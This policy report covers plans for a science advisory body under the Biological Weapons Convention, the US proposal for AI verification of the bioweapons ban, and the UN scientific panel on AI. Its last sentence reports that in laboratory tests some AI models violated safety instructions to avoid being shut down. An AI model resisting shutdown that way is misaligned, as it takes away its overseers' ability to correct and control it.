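Diplomats call this arrangement a hybrid, and it was already under discussion when the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the BWC* (2021). A single open body would let every government be heard, and governments are more likely to trust a report if someone they chose helped to write it. But such a body would be poorly suited to analysis. If all 189 members sent an expert, a four-day meeting at the UN's usual six hours a day would give each expert less than eight minutes to speak.

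A committee of 25 people is small enough to debate evidence and draft a text, but at least 164 of the convention's members would have nobody on it. Most of those members would be developing countries, which are already wary of export controls. A selective committee might write a better report but convince fewer governments.

The hybrid is meant to combine the trust of the first with the competence of the second. It costs more than either alone and produces many documents. In February, some delegations complained that the draft called for too many reports, and speakers referred to "factual" and "substantive" reports without explaining the difference.

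### The rehearsal in Trieste

The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, tested the hybrid before delegations had a draft. In November 2023, it and the US National Academies simulated the open body in an online meeting, running the same agenda twice in one day to suit different time zones. A smaller group simulated the committee in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024. The Trieste meeting had 38 participants from 32 countries and 20 online observers, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's report on it, *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024).

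The subject was AI. Peter McGrath of the partnership was chair, with vice-chairs from Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, Switzerland and the United States, and rapporteurs from Iran and Argentina. After three briefings and a general discussion, the participants split into two groups. Each group answered the same four questions, on how AI could help or harm international cooperation and security. Jonathan Forman, an American scientist who played the science adviser, drafted a report overnight. The participants then edited it and accepted it as an accurate record. The organisers thought an established board would need about a month for this step.

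The findings describe AI as it was in early 2024. Participants noted that AI's output is digital, so making a physical product still requires a laboratory, equipment and skilled people. They judged that protein design tools did not scale up to viruses and microbes, and that models could not reason well enough to develop research questions. They thought the design of toxic proteins was the most immediately relevant issue for the BWC, and that a temporary working group could study it. They knew of no reported attempt to make a biological weapon with AI. Some worried that excitement about AI would distract from older threats, which might be easier to carry out. Participants also saw ways AI could support the treaty, such as screening DNA orders and summarising members' confidence-building reports.

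The participants expected the main themes of their group discussions to stay relevant for at least five years, and the themes have. But their account of the limits of design tools was out of date, at least for small viruses, well before the next Review Conference could have considered it. The first Evo model came out in the same week as the meeting, and nineteen months later its developers and their colleagues reported working viruses with AI-designed genomes. The participants had partly foreseen such progress, since they wanted a continuous review of AI and noted that some limits might ease.

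The organisers' report, InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024), says that the hybrid design "is not a political compromise" and that each stage added something of its own. The evidence for this is thin. By the report's own account, the Trieste groups in the second stage raised many of the same issues as the online meeting in the first, and the organisers did not try a single body for comparison.

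The rehearsal was also easier than the real mechanism would be. The organisers chose the experts themselves, mainly on scientific credentials, and gave them personal name tags to show that they did not represent their countries. In the real mechanism, governments will nominate the experts. The participants did not try to write recommendations, so nobody had to accept an unwelcome one. They could even leave a contradiction in the report, which lists AI both as a way to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries and as something that could widen it, and explains that the people who made the first point had not considered the cost. Still, the exercise showed that qualified people from every region will come if they get help with visas, and that they can produce a usable text in two days.

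The InterAcademy Partnership presented the results to delegates in Geneva on 11 December 2024, the same week Russia blocked the plan to set up the mechanisms early.

### The chemical weapons board

Delegates most often cite the model of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its Scientific Advisory Board was among the examples discussed at a meeting that UNIDIR and the BWC secretariat held on 20 August 2026, during the working group's session. UNIDIR's *Designing a science and technology advisory mechanism for the BWC* (2026) describes a board of 25 members who serve in a personal capacity for rotating terms, with an informal balance of regions and genders. Speakers at the meeting who had experience of such boards said that recording scientists' disagreements in the final report is often more useful than hiding them.

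The body proposed in the BWC draft would have the same number of seats as the OPCW's scientific advisory board, members who also serve in a personal capacity, and a similar provision for minority views. But the draft has no equivalent of the OPCW's Director-General, who appoints the board from governments' nominees, receives its advice and can set up temporary working groups after consulting it. After a conference on AI in Rabat in October 2024, the OPCW used this power to set up a temporary group on the subject. The group began work in 2025 and is studying the risks AI poses to the chemical weapons ban and how AI could help carry it out.

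A BWC group on AI would be harder to start than one at the OPCW, whose head can launch such a study without the members' permission. Under the October 2025 draft, the chair of the mechanism would propose the group to all members, and it would form only if none objected in writing by a deadline and enough money arrived. A single government could therefore block it.

### Balance among the experts

Nearly all delegations want the text on selecting experts to mention geography and gender. In August Niger asked for wording that the membership must reflect "equitable geographical representation". It objected to "with due reflection of" because that phrase would require only an effort, not a result. Cuba, South Africa, Panama, Algeria and Thailand supported Niger's proposal. On gender, most speakers preferred the standard UN term "gender balance", while Iran preferred "equal opportunities for participation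 of men and women". The United States wanted none of this language. When asked whether the United States could join the others, its delegate answered "regrettably, we cannot" and gave no reason.

Quotas might exclude the best-qualified people, since expertise in AI and biology is concentrated in a few countries. The organisers in Trieste found suitable experts while balancing region, gender and career stage, which is some evidence against this. However, they could search the networks of 150 academies. If each government may nominate only a few people, there will be fewer candidates to choose from, so the balance will depend on whom governments nominate as well as on the wording of the rules.

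### Conflicts of interest

The longest argument about the experts' independence was over a paragraph that would require each committee member to declare any activity that could affect their impartiality. Many members would probably have something to declare, since the October 2025 draft provided for members from biotechnology companies and "defence and military organisations" as well as universities.

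Meyer, a Brazilian diplomat who has to sign a similar declaration for work, kept asking what would happen to an expert who lied, and whether others should blame the expert or the government that nominated them. Cuba said nobody could check the declarations. Russia wanted to drop the paragraph because it thought that a government vouches for its nominee and that rivals could use unfounded accusations to block an expert's work.

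Canada's delegate, who has a scientific background, replied that scientists make such declarations all the time and that they are not meant as punishment. The United States added that people without any conflict of interest may have less useful experience, so the aim should be to let readers judge the advice in context. France proposed that experts declare their interests before their appointment, and Peru proposed that they keep doing so throughout their term. India suggested making the declaration voluntary, but Panama thought this would weaken the mechanism.

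The October 2025 draft addressed Meyer's question by letting the chair ask a member with a conflict to stand aside, and suspend or dismiss one who broke the code of conduct. Germany recalled that delegations had since deleted language on this point. The OPCW board has such a rule and also invites members to report one another's conflicts. India mentioned worries that the chemical treaty's experience had politicised the issue, while Poland said it had never seen a government abuse the rule. Richard Guthrie of CBW Events, who has sat on advisory committees, thinks experts take declarations seriously because they fear for their reputations. That is plausible for a university professor, but less so for a scientist whose career depends on the government that sent them.

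### Who sets the agenda

Under the October 2025 draft, the Review Conference would choose broad themes by consensus, and the annual meeting could assign narrower topics within them. Members disagree about the annual meeting's powers, so the August version refers instead to topics from the Review Conference and "any additional topic approved by state parties". Delegations accepted the paragraph on topics on 21 August. One government may still be able to keep an awkward subject off the list, depending on how members approve additional topics.

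Another, possibly more important phrase in the August draft has the mechanism monitor developments and report on them to members "upon their request". Read strictly, this would prevent the scientists from warning about something no government had thought to ask about, and such warnings are much of the reason for having them.

Some experts would rather choose the first topic now. In UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations*, Cassidy Nelson proposes that the convention's members name AI and the life sciences as the first theme when they create the mechanism, because "AI model updates happen in weeks" while diplomacy takes years. Otherwise, the mechanism might spend its first year waiting for a topic. But the theme is so broad that it could require many times the six days of meetings available to the mechanism's 25 members.

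A narrower task would suit the committee better, and UNIDIR's second dialogue, on 21 August, offered several candidates. RAND has an index that grades AI tools for biology by risk, so that governments can identify the worrying ones without restricting the rest. VERTIC, a British organisation that works on verification, and King's College London traced hypothetical routes to a biological weapon and asked which activities along the way outsiders could observe. They found that the existing confidence-building reports left important gaps. The committee could check the assumptions behind such work and tell members how far to rely on it.

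### Would governments politicise the advice, or ignore it?

The mechanism is already subject to political bargaining. On 18 August Russia refused to confirm paragraphs on its leadership, topics and reserve list until other delegations accepted a paragraph in a different part of the report. Governments will nominate all the permanent members, and the experts are supposed to adopt their reports by consensus. An expert acting on a government's instructions could use the consensus rule to remove a finding. The provision for minority views helps, because it gives the other experts a reason to publish the disagreement instead of weakening the text until everyone accepts it. It would work better if the majority could also adopt a report over one member's objection, but Meyer postponed the question of consensus.

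Indifference may be the more likely problem. In February Guthrie observed that many of the delegates who spoke had no direct experience of scientific advice and assumed that officials ask a question, experts answer it and officials act. In practice the wording of the question shapes the answer, and the experts may know of something important that nobody asked about. Guthrie therefore warned against fixing the form of the reports too rigidly in advance. Speakers at the UNIDIR dialogue said the experience of the UN Secretary-General's scientific board shows that advice has an effect only after someone explains it to diplomats in short papers and informal briefings. The three new secretariat posts may matter as much for this as the 25 scientists.

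Member states can take years to act on even well-explained advice. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board had told them for years that chemicals meant to incapacitate people could not properly be called non-lethal. In December 2021 they finally decided, by 85 votes to 10, that police use of one class of these chemicals as an aerosol was inconsistent with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The BWC in practice makes decisions by consensus, so any one of the ten opposing states could have blocked such a decision there.

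The yearly reports would also go to an annual treaty meeting that has barely been able to open. But governments can do much about biological risk without a collective decision, such as supervising laboratories or licensing exports. A health or trade ministry in a country with few specialists could act on a good report the month it came out. Such a ministry would mainly need the reports to come every year and contain definite findings, whether or not delegates in Geneva ever discussed them.

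If the 2027 Review Conference approves the mechanism, the Review Group would hold its first meeting within about three months, and the committee would meet after that. Governments would probably receive the first report in 2028, six years after they decided to develop the body.

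## The American proposal to verify the bioweapons ban with AI

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would head a push to make countries obey the Biological Weapons Convention, and promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Such a system might allow the convention's members to find out whether one of them is cheating, which neither a science body nor a cooperation fund would do.

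### What Washington announced and what it did next

Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the proposal. According to the transcript in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), he blamed the Covid pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas", a disputed theory, and said many countries were still doing dangerous research on man-made pathogens. He hoped the UN could play a constructive role, and called the project an early test of how good AI is. He did not say what the system would examine, who would run it or what would happen if it found something. Neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. The Washington Times (2025) took one unclear sentence in the speech to mean that the convention would hold a meeting with world leaders, but only the regular sessions in Geneva followed.

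Most governments said nothing in public about the proposal, but Russia quickly called it "brilliant", as Fluegel (2025) noted in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The praise was unexpected, because Russia had spent years accusing the United States over laboratories in Ukraine. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also welcomed the announcement. In *Statement on Biological Weapons*, Filippa Lentzos (2025) saw both an opportunity to modernise the convention and a responsibility to do it in a way that builds confidence.

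American diplomats repeated the offer in October 2025 at the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, but in less specific terms. In the general debate, the United States said that Trump had encouraged countries to join an American-led "AI verification initiative". On 22 October, it spoke of "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcement, verification and implementation. Five days later, the *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) predicted that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements generally. To save money, the delegation had also decided to introduce no resolutions of its own that year, although a resolution is the usual way to ask the Assembly to support an idea.

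The United States did not submit a paper on the proposal to the BWC working group's December 2025 meeting. It briefed several delegations privately and then held a lunchtime event on 15 December, outside the formal meeting. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed three questions for discussion, the first of which was "What exactly is AI?"

Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, gave the main speech. He suggested that AI could improve the yearly confidence-building reports and help states fill them in. It could also, he said, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect an attack early, help trace its source, and screen DNA orders. He returned to verification in his last paragraph, calling for "new thinking" without mentioning AI. Officials from three other departments talked mostly about uses such as drug development and pandemic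 monitoring. According to The Trench, they sidestepped questions from a non-governmental representative about how to show that an AI system works and how to maintain people's confidence in it.

No working paper, pilot project or budget for the system has become public since then. In March 2026 Smith and colleagues wrote that AI verification had not gone beyond exploratory discussion within the BWC. In the February and August sessions, American delegates argued about the scope of verification and the words "legally binding", but the daily reports by CBW Events contain nothing about an AI system. When the August session opened, the only working paper submitted was from Iran, about attacks on medical and biological facilities.

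Trump addressed the General Assembly again on 22 September 2026. He called warnings about AI safety a hoax and said he would not stifle the industry's growth. A Reuters summary, published as The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026), covers his remarks on AI at some length but does not mention biological weapons. In August, however, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* had reported that his administration was reviving biosecurity work, after earlier cuts, because of fears that AI could enable an attack. Protecting a country against attacks is a different task from checking whether other states obey a treaty. Two days after the speech, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* described a "leadership vacuum" on AI and biological weapons.

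### The protocol the United States rejected in 2001

The announcement surprised diplomats because the United States had resisted verification of the BWC for more than two decades. The treaty's negotiators had left inspections out in the early 1970s, partly because the Soviet Union would not accept them. After the discovery of large secret programmes in the Soviet Union and Iraq, members tried to add inspections. In 1992 and 1993 a group of government experts known as VEREX studied 21 possible measures, from satellite surveillance to inspections. They concluded that no single measure would be enough but some combinations could be useful.

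Negotiations on a protocol, a binding addition to the treaty, began in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had written a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required each state to declare its most relevant sites, such as biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. A new international organisation would have visited randomly chosen declared sites and asked about unclear declarations. It could also have investigated suspected violations, including at undeclared sites.

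On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft protocol even with changes. The United States argued mainly that the protocol would not catch cheats, because a government could leave an illicit laboratory off its declaration or give visitors an innocent explanation for it. It also argued that honest states would carry the burden. Washington feared that visitors would learn secrets about American biodefence and American drug and biotechnology companies, and that other countries would use the protocol to weaken export controls.

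The protocol's supporters wanted visits to make cheating riskier and harder, since a government would have to keep up a cover story in front of experts who could return. They had never expected visits to prove anyone innocent. The text let hosts restrict access to protect secrets. Each restriction made the protocol easier to accept but weaker, and American negotiators had asked for several. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the Review Conference adjourned for a year.

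Later administrations supported other ways of strengthening the treaty but were wary of the word "verification". In 2022 Secretary of State Antony Blinken proposed an expert group to study measures that would "enhance assurances of compliance". Later that year, members created a working group that put verification back on the agenda after 21 years. Trump's speech went further than any American statement in that time.

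An AI system that works from documents and public data would deal with one of the American objections of 2001, since no inspector would have to enter an American company. But it would not deal with the main objection, because a government that can leave a laboratory off a declaration can also keep it out of public records. A remote system is also easier to deceive than an inspector who can open doors and question staff.

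### Why biology is hard to check

Nuclear inspectors can measure how much uranium enters and leaves a plant, and a discrepancy is evidence that some is missing. This accounting does not work for microbes because they multiply. A laboratory can keep a very small sample for years and grow a large amount only when needed, so the quantity present during an inspection reveals little. Sites are also easy to clean quickly, and many contain commercial secrets, as Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out.

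The larger difficulty is that the treaty bans purposes rather than substances, so an inspector has to decide whether a site's activities fit its owners' stated purpose. An inspector should ask why a vaccine plant has far more capacity than any vaccine programme needs, or why it has military guards and no sales, but there may be a good explanation. According to CBW Events, analysts regard this rule about purposes as the key to verification, but diplomats rarely mention it directly.

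Some experts have concluded that true verification is impossible, according to Fluegel, but whether it is depends on how verification is defined. No inspection system for any weapon catches every violation. BWC delegations accepted this when they discussed verification in August 2025, but CBW Events reports that they did not say how much certainty would be enough. Most agreed that each state should first collect data and declare it to an international body for evaluation, but they disagreed about what should happen next. Some also objected to the use of "open sources", which an AI system would depend on, without explaining whether they meant scientific journals, satellite pictures or social media.

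### The procedures that already exist

Members that suspect a violation can use two procedures in the treaty, and one outside it if someone reports an attack.

| Procedure | Who can start it | What it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation under Article V | Any BWC member | A meeting of members to hear the accusation and the reply | A joint finding needs consensus |
| Complaint under Article VI | Any BWC member | An investigation ordered by the Security Council | Any permanent member can veto it |
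| Secretary-General's investigation | Any UN member | Experts examine a reported attack | Covers only use, and a government can refuse entry |

In June 2022, Russia requested a formal consultation under the Biological Weapons Convention about laboratories in Ukraine that had received American money. Members had held only one such meeting before, in 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest. Ukraine and the United States replied that the laboratories did public health work and that the money had helped them store dangerous microbes safely. The consultation ended in September without a joint finding. Russia then complained to the Security Council, which voted down its proposal for an investigation. Arms Control Today (2024) lists the Russian accusations among the events that led members to discuss verification again.

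AI probably would not have settled that case. Both sides knew where the laboratories were and who had paid for them, but they disagreed about their purpose. Software can compare a laboratory's publications and budgets with its stated purpose, but Russia would not have accepted an American system's conclusion that they matched. A visit by experts whom both sides trusted might have helped, but the BWC provides no such experts.

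The Secretary-General's power to investigate dates from the 1980s. It relies on experts and laboratories that governments nominate in advance, because the UN has no standing team. One such mission confirmed in 2013 that sarin, a nerve agent, had been used in Syria. No Secretary-General has used the power to investigate a biological attack. Several delegations said in August 2025 that the arrangement should not change until a verification system for the BWC was in force, since it is the only procedure that can send experts to a site without a vote in the Security Council.

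### What AI could do

The most practical use of AI is to compare the confidence-building reports that states submit. These arrive as scanned forms, electronic templates and free text, in several languages, so comparing two countries or two years has to be done by hand. A language model can turn the reports into one table of laboratories, activities and laws, as Smith and colleagues suggest. It can then flag a laboratory that was in last year's report but is missing from this year's, or a law that a state cites but has since repealed. A government could run the same check on its own report before sending it.

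Gaps in the reports limit what such comparisons can find. As of mid-2025, only 60 of the 189 members had reported every year since 2020. Another 76 had reported in some of those years, and 35 had never sent a report since the system began in 1987. Smith and colleagues, like Bhutan's delegation, blame a lack of resources for most of the gaps. If they are right, AI would help more by drafting reports than by examining them. A national official often has to gather information from ministries of health, agriculture, defence and science. A tool that finds last year's answers and prepares a draft would save much of that work. Nobody has yet used AI for BWC reporting in this way, although customs services and financial regulators already use it for similar work.

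AI could also search open sources such as budgets, purchasing notices, patents, scientific papers and health reports, which exist in more languages and quantities than any small office could read. Georgetown Security Studies Review gives the example of a laboratory that suddenly stops publishing in a field. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly guessed that they were working on a bomb. But laboratories also stop publishing when a grant ends or a professor retires.

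Trade records have the best track record in detecting biological weapons programs. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors learned that Iraq had imported tonnes of the nutrient medium that laboratories use to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. Iraq could not account for it, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological agents. AI could look for such mismatches across millions of customs entries. But the inspectors in Iraq needed more than the import figures, which they used to decide what to ask about. They had been in the country for four years, had the right to demand documents and visit sites, and could keep asking until Iraq ran out of explanations.

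AI might also help investigate a reported attack. It could sort satellite images before investigators travel, or help scientists compare a microbe's genome with known strains and judge whether someone had altered it. Governments would probably accept this use most easily, because the investigators would remain responsible for the findings and could check the AI's results against samples and interviews.

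### What AI could not do

Such a system could not determine intent. It could detect that a site's purchases do not match its published work, but the mismatch might be due to a weapons program, a commercial secret or a poorly maintained website. To find out, someone would still have to ask the government and, if the answer is unconvincing, visit the site. Smith and colleagues also note that many of the proposed sources, such as social media and early drafts of scientific papers, are incomplete and easy to misread without context.

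The errors would also fall unevenly, because countries that publish a great deal give a system more material to flag than closed countries do. Georgetown Security Studies Review notes that of 113 states that sent confidence-building reports, 74 restricted access to them. A system that used only public reports would therefore have declarations from only 39 of the 189 members. Other members may read the restricted reports, so a system run by the secretariat could include them, but it would still have no reports from the states that send none. Governments would have a reason to publish less if doing so drew fewer questions.

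A state that knows what the software looks for can also feed it misleading information. This problem is worse for AI verification than for most uses of AI, because members are unlikely to trust a system unless they can find out how it works, but the more they know, the more easily a cheating member can avoid detection.

Governments would probably object if one country or company controlled the proposed AI system, and the United States has not said whether it would let others inspect or operate it. The BWC has no body that could evaluate the system's output, hear a government's reply and decide what to do. Smith and colleagues warn that without agreed rules on data and testing, AI might increase disagreement. Any government can already run such software on public data and raise its suspicions under Article V. A shared system would therefore be useful mainly if other states accepted its results,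 which would require negotiation.

Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes starting with a voluntary one-year trial that uses only existing reports and public information. A state whose data raised concern would receive an explanation and time to reply in writing before anyone requested a consultation. The organisers would judge the trial by whether reports became more complete, how many questions states resolved and whether participants found it fair. These are sensible tests of whether members would accept such a system, but they would not show whether it detects cheating. To test detection, the organisers could add records of invented illicit laboratories to the data and count how many the software found.

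### How false alarms pile up

Even an accurate tool would produce mostly false alarms, because illicit sites are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 10,000 relevant facilities, 5 of them illicit, and that an AI tool catches 90 percent of the illicit ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest.

On average the tool flags 4.5 of the 5 illicit facilities. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,995 legitimate ones, which is about 500. The share of flags that are correct is therefore

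4.5 / (4.5 + 499.75) ≈ 0.9 percent.

More than 99 out of every 100 flagged facilities have done nothing wrong. The result depends heavily on how often the tool wrongly flags a legitimate site:

| Legitimate facilities wrongly flagged | Number of false alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | About 500 | 0.9 percent |
| 1 percent | About 100 | 4.3 percent |
| 0.1 percent | About 10 | 31 percent |
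| 0.01 percent | About 1 | 82 percent |

Catching more of the illicit sites makes much less difference. If the tool found all five but still wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others, only 1 percent of its flags would be correct.

A tool with a 5 percent error rate would still be of some use. A facility it flagged would be about 18 times as likely to be illicit as one chosen at random, which has a 0.05 percent chance. Whether that is good enough depends on how the results are used. Analysts could re-examine 500 flagged facilities in a few months. Inspecting them all would be harder. The chemical weapons organisation, which has a staff of several hundred, inspected about 240 industrial sites a year before the pandemic. A government that publicly accused all 500 facilities would be wrong about almost all of them.

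A second test could narrow the list. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 4 illicit facilities and 25 legitimate ones would remain, and 14 percent of the flags would be correct. But two AI tools that read the same public records would tend to make the same mistakes, so the second test has to use different information, such as the government's answers to questions or findings from a visit.

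The example also assumes that someone knows the error rates. To show with 95 percent confidence that a tool wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate facilities, its developers would have to run it on about 3,000 such facilities without a false alarm. They would first need to be sure that all 3,000 were legitimate, which is what the tool is meant to determine. The detection rate is even harder to measure, because historians know of only a few secret weapons programmes since 1975, and the records of most of them predate the internet.

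### A political opening or an empty promise

Jean Pascal Zanders, who writes The Trench and has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, doubts that there was ever a plan. A serious initiative would normally have produced a concept note or a working paper within three months, and this one produced neither. Zanders could remember only three earlier visits to BWC meetings by American officials of DiNanno's rank or higher, in 2001, 2009 and 2011, and all three officials spoke in the meeting itself, not at a lunchtime event. Trump departed from the script to talk about nuclear weapons and AI but not about verification or the convention, which suggested to Zanders that Trump did not know much about them. Zanders accepts, however, that the whole administration had probably approved the scripted words.

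Lucas Fluegel did not defend the technical idea either, writing that AI would not be a panacea, but thought experts were making a mistake by analysing the details at all. Trump, who distrusts international organisations, had praised one of their treaties, Russia had approved, and a working group was already meeting to strengthen the convention. Fluegel argued that members should therefore offer Trump something he would want to support, and suggested that the United States supply American AI tools to poorer countries for medical research and for writing their confidence-building reports. This would count as cooperation under Article X, and Washington could present it as a success for American technology.

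Fluegel published this on 4 December 2025, four days before the working group met, and warned that the administration might drop the commitment if nobody responded quickly. Events since then support Zanders on the content of the proposal, but they also fit Fluegel's warning. Nobody can know whether a warmer response from other delegations would have kept Washington interested. Russia's approval meant little, since eleven days later its objections kept the annual meeting from starting work.

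The exchange Fluegel proposed would also have been harder to arrange than the commentary implies. Developing countries want exporters to block fewer of their equipment purchases, and free software is a poor substitute. Many also lack the computing power and trained staff to run AI tools, and might worry about depending on a foreign supplier for reports on their own laboratories. The United States wants to limit the future verification talks to the ban itself, which suits a system for detecting violations but leaves Article X out of the negotiations.

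The working group's draft report proposes a group on verification. If the 2027 Review Conference sets it up, any member could ask it for a trial of AI. The United States would then have to provide the details it left out in 2025, including who would control the system and what a government could do if wrongly flagged.

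## The UN scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reports to governments on what researchers know about AI, and governments discuss what to do about it at the Dialogue, but neither body can make rules. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members less than five months after President Trump offered the General Assembly an AI system to police the bioweapons ban.

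### Origins and American objections

Both bodies grew out of the work of the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of about 38 experts that Guterres set up in October 2023. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank AEI, traces the idea further back, to his 2020 plan for digital cooperation. In March 2024 the group briefed governments on its proposals. Lynch (2024) reported in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* that these included a scientific panel that would report every six months, a yearly meeting on governance, a small AI office in the UN secretariat and a fund starting at $10 billion. The experts thought it was too early for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Guterres had suggested in 2023.

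The Biden administration replied by sending other governments a confidential paper that called all such proposals "premature". It argued that existing UN agencies already worked on AI, that a new forum might duplicate older ones on digital policy, and that a scientific panel might never reach consensus on technical questions. Washington had supported other UN work on AI. In March 2024 it led negotiations on an Assembly resolution on safe AI, which more than 120 countries co-sponsored. China wanted the UN to be "the main channel for AI governance".

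Some UN agencies also had doubts. According to Lynch's diplomatic sources, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO both argued that they already did what the Secretary-General's technology envoy was proposing. The ITU hosts a yearly AI conference, and UNESCO has written ethical guidelines.

Governments nevertheless committed to a panel and a dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. A draft of the compact had already cut the fund's starting money to $100 million, and in mid-2026 the fund was still only a proposal.

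Costa Rica and Spain then led the negotiations on how the two bodies would work. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the main dispute was over governments' influence on the panel. He says developing countries wanted governments to have some say over its administration and a larger part in nominating its experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to protect the panel from technology companies. Governments could not agree on detailed working rules, so they left those rules out.

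The General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United States could have requested a vote but did not. At the same meeting, it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

### What the resolution allows

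The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for a panel of 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Each year they review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in one report, but do no research of their own. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they may add shorter briefs on single topics. They can consult outside experts, but the resolution gives them no right to demand information from companies or governments.

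The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, academics and civil society take part. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a non-binding summary. For the second Dialogue, the co-chairs must also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact.

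Both bodies depend on existing UN resources and on voluntary contributions, which have to be public.

The resolution's preamble limits the activities of the panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain", wording that governments tightened over successive drafts. The second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) mentioned the non-military domain only in describing the compact. The third added that the resolution did not cover the military development or use of AI, and the fourth, of 17 July, extended the limit to everything the two bodies do. A preamble normally explains a resolution while the numbered paragraphs carry the decisions, so a lawyer could dispute how binding the clause is, but the panel treats it as binding. Other Assembly resolutions and the talks on autonomous weapons deal with military AI.

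The panel concluded that misuse of biology also falls outside its mandate where it concerns the military domain. It may therefore examine whether a chatbot helps an individual make a pathogen, but not whether it helps an army do so. In practice, the exclusion may limit the panel's work less than it seems to, because much of the evidence, such as findings on how well a model solves laboratory problems, applies to anyone who uses the model.

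### Choosing the members

The Secretary-General had to publish an open call and propose 40 people to the Assembly. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not apply. More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated. ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026).

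The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Their elected co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Most of the others work on AI or on its uses and effects. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) notes that Jian Wang, one of the Chinese members, founded Alibaba's cloud computing business. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company.

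An appointment of this kind would normally pass without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, a summary of the debate, gives the result:

| Vote | States | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 117, among them China, Russia and most American allies | Fair inclusion of developing countries; a shared basis of evidence |
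| Against | United States | The panel and Dialogue are a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" |
| Against | Paraguay | None recorded |
| Abstained | Ukraine | Possible conflict of interest of the expert whom Russia nominated |
| Abstained | Tunisia | None recorded |

Another 72 members did not vote. Ukraine said it supported the panel but objected to one person, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

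The American position had hardened since 2024. The Biden administration had thought new bodies unnecessary for the time being, but the Trump administration told the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel cannot regulate anything or even recommend a regulation, so this objection misdescribes it. The worry that regulation might follow is more reasonable, because many supporters hope that shared evidence will lead to shared rules.

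Britain voted in favour but asked the members to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

### The preliminary report

The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. It met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). At the launch, Ressa said that the members had written the report in about a month and a half, with figures through May, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. They synthesised published work and did not test any models.

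The text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. This is a sensible way to get 40 strangers to agree quickly, but a possible catastrophe on which experts disagree is likely to get only a sentence or two. The panel says its mandate includes documenting scientific disagreements, yet readers cannot tell which passages its members disputed.

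Ressa summed up the findings by saying that the pace of AI is not slowing, power over it is concentrating, and nobody can guarantee control. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be very hard for AI, the best score rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. The United States has 75 percent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 percent. Private companies produced 91 percent of the notable models of 2025. In laboratory tests, some models violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

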